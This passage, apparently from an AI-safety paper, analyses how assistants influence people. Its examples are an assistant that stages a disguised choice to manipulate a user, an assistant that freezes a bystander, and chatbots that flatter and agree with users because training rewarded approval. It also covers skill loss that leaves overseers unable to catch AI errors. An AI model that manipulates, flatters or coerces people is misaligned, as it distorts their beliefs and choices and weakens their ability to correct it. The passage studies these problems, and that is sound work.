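An assistant can influence someone harmfully without intending to. One way to tell whether the influence is intended is to ask whether the assistant's plan would still work if the influence failed. The disguised computer is useful to the assistant only if it changes the person's choice, so the disguise is deliberate manipulation, even though the person benefits. Freezing a bystander is also deliberate, but it works by force rather than through anyone's beliefs. The harm to the bystander in the corner is a side effect, because the assistant would have helped the user just as well if that bystander had been free.

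The chatbot conversations are harder to classify. The chatbot most often risked distorting users' beliefs by flattering them and agreeing with them. It might do this because training rewarded approval or because it misjudged what the user said. The transcripts look the same either way, but the remedies differ. A designer can reduce manipulation by removing what the AI gains from it, for example by letting it ask a question instead of staging a choice, whereas side effects continue until the AI's objective accounts for the people they affect.

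People can lose skills even when every act of help is welcome and honest. The measures of empowerment described above mostly don't detect this loss. Du and colleagues assume that the person can move to any adjacent free square, so their measure would not drop if the person forgot how. Yang and colleagues look only three steps ahead, but skills fade over months. Detecting the loss would mean testing people without the AI, before and after they have used it for some time.

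Sharma and colleagues don't count loss of skill as disempowerment unless the person needs the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their example is a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS. That seems right as long as the GPS works. But people who are supposed to correct an AI or take over from it need the skills to do so. A navigator who can't check the position any other way may not notice when the GPS is wrong, and can't do much about it if they do notice.
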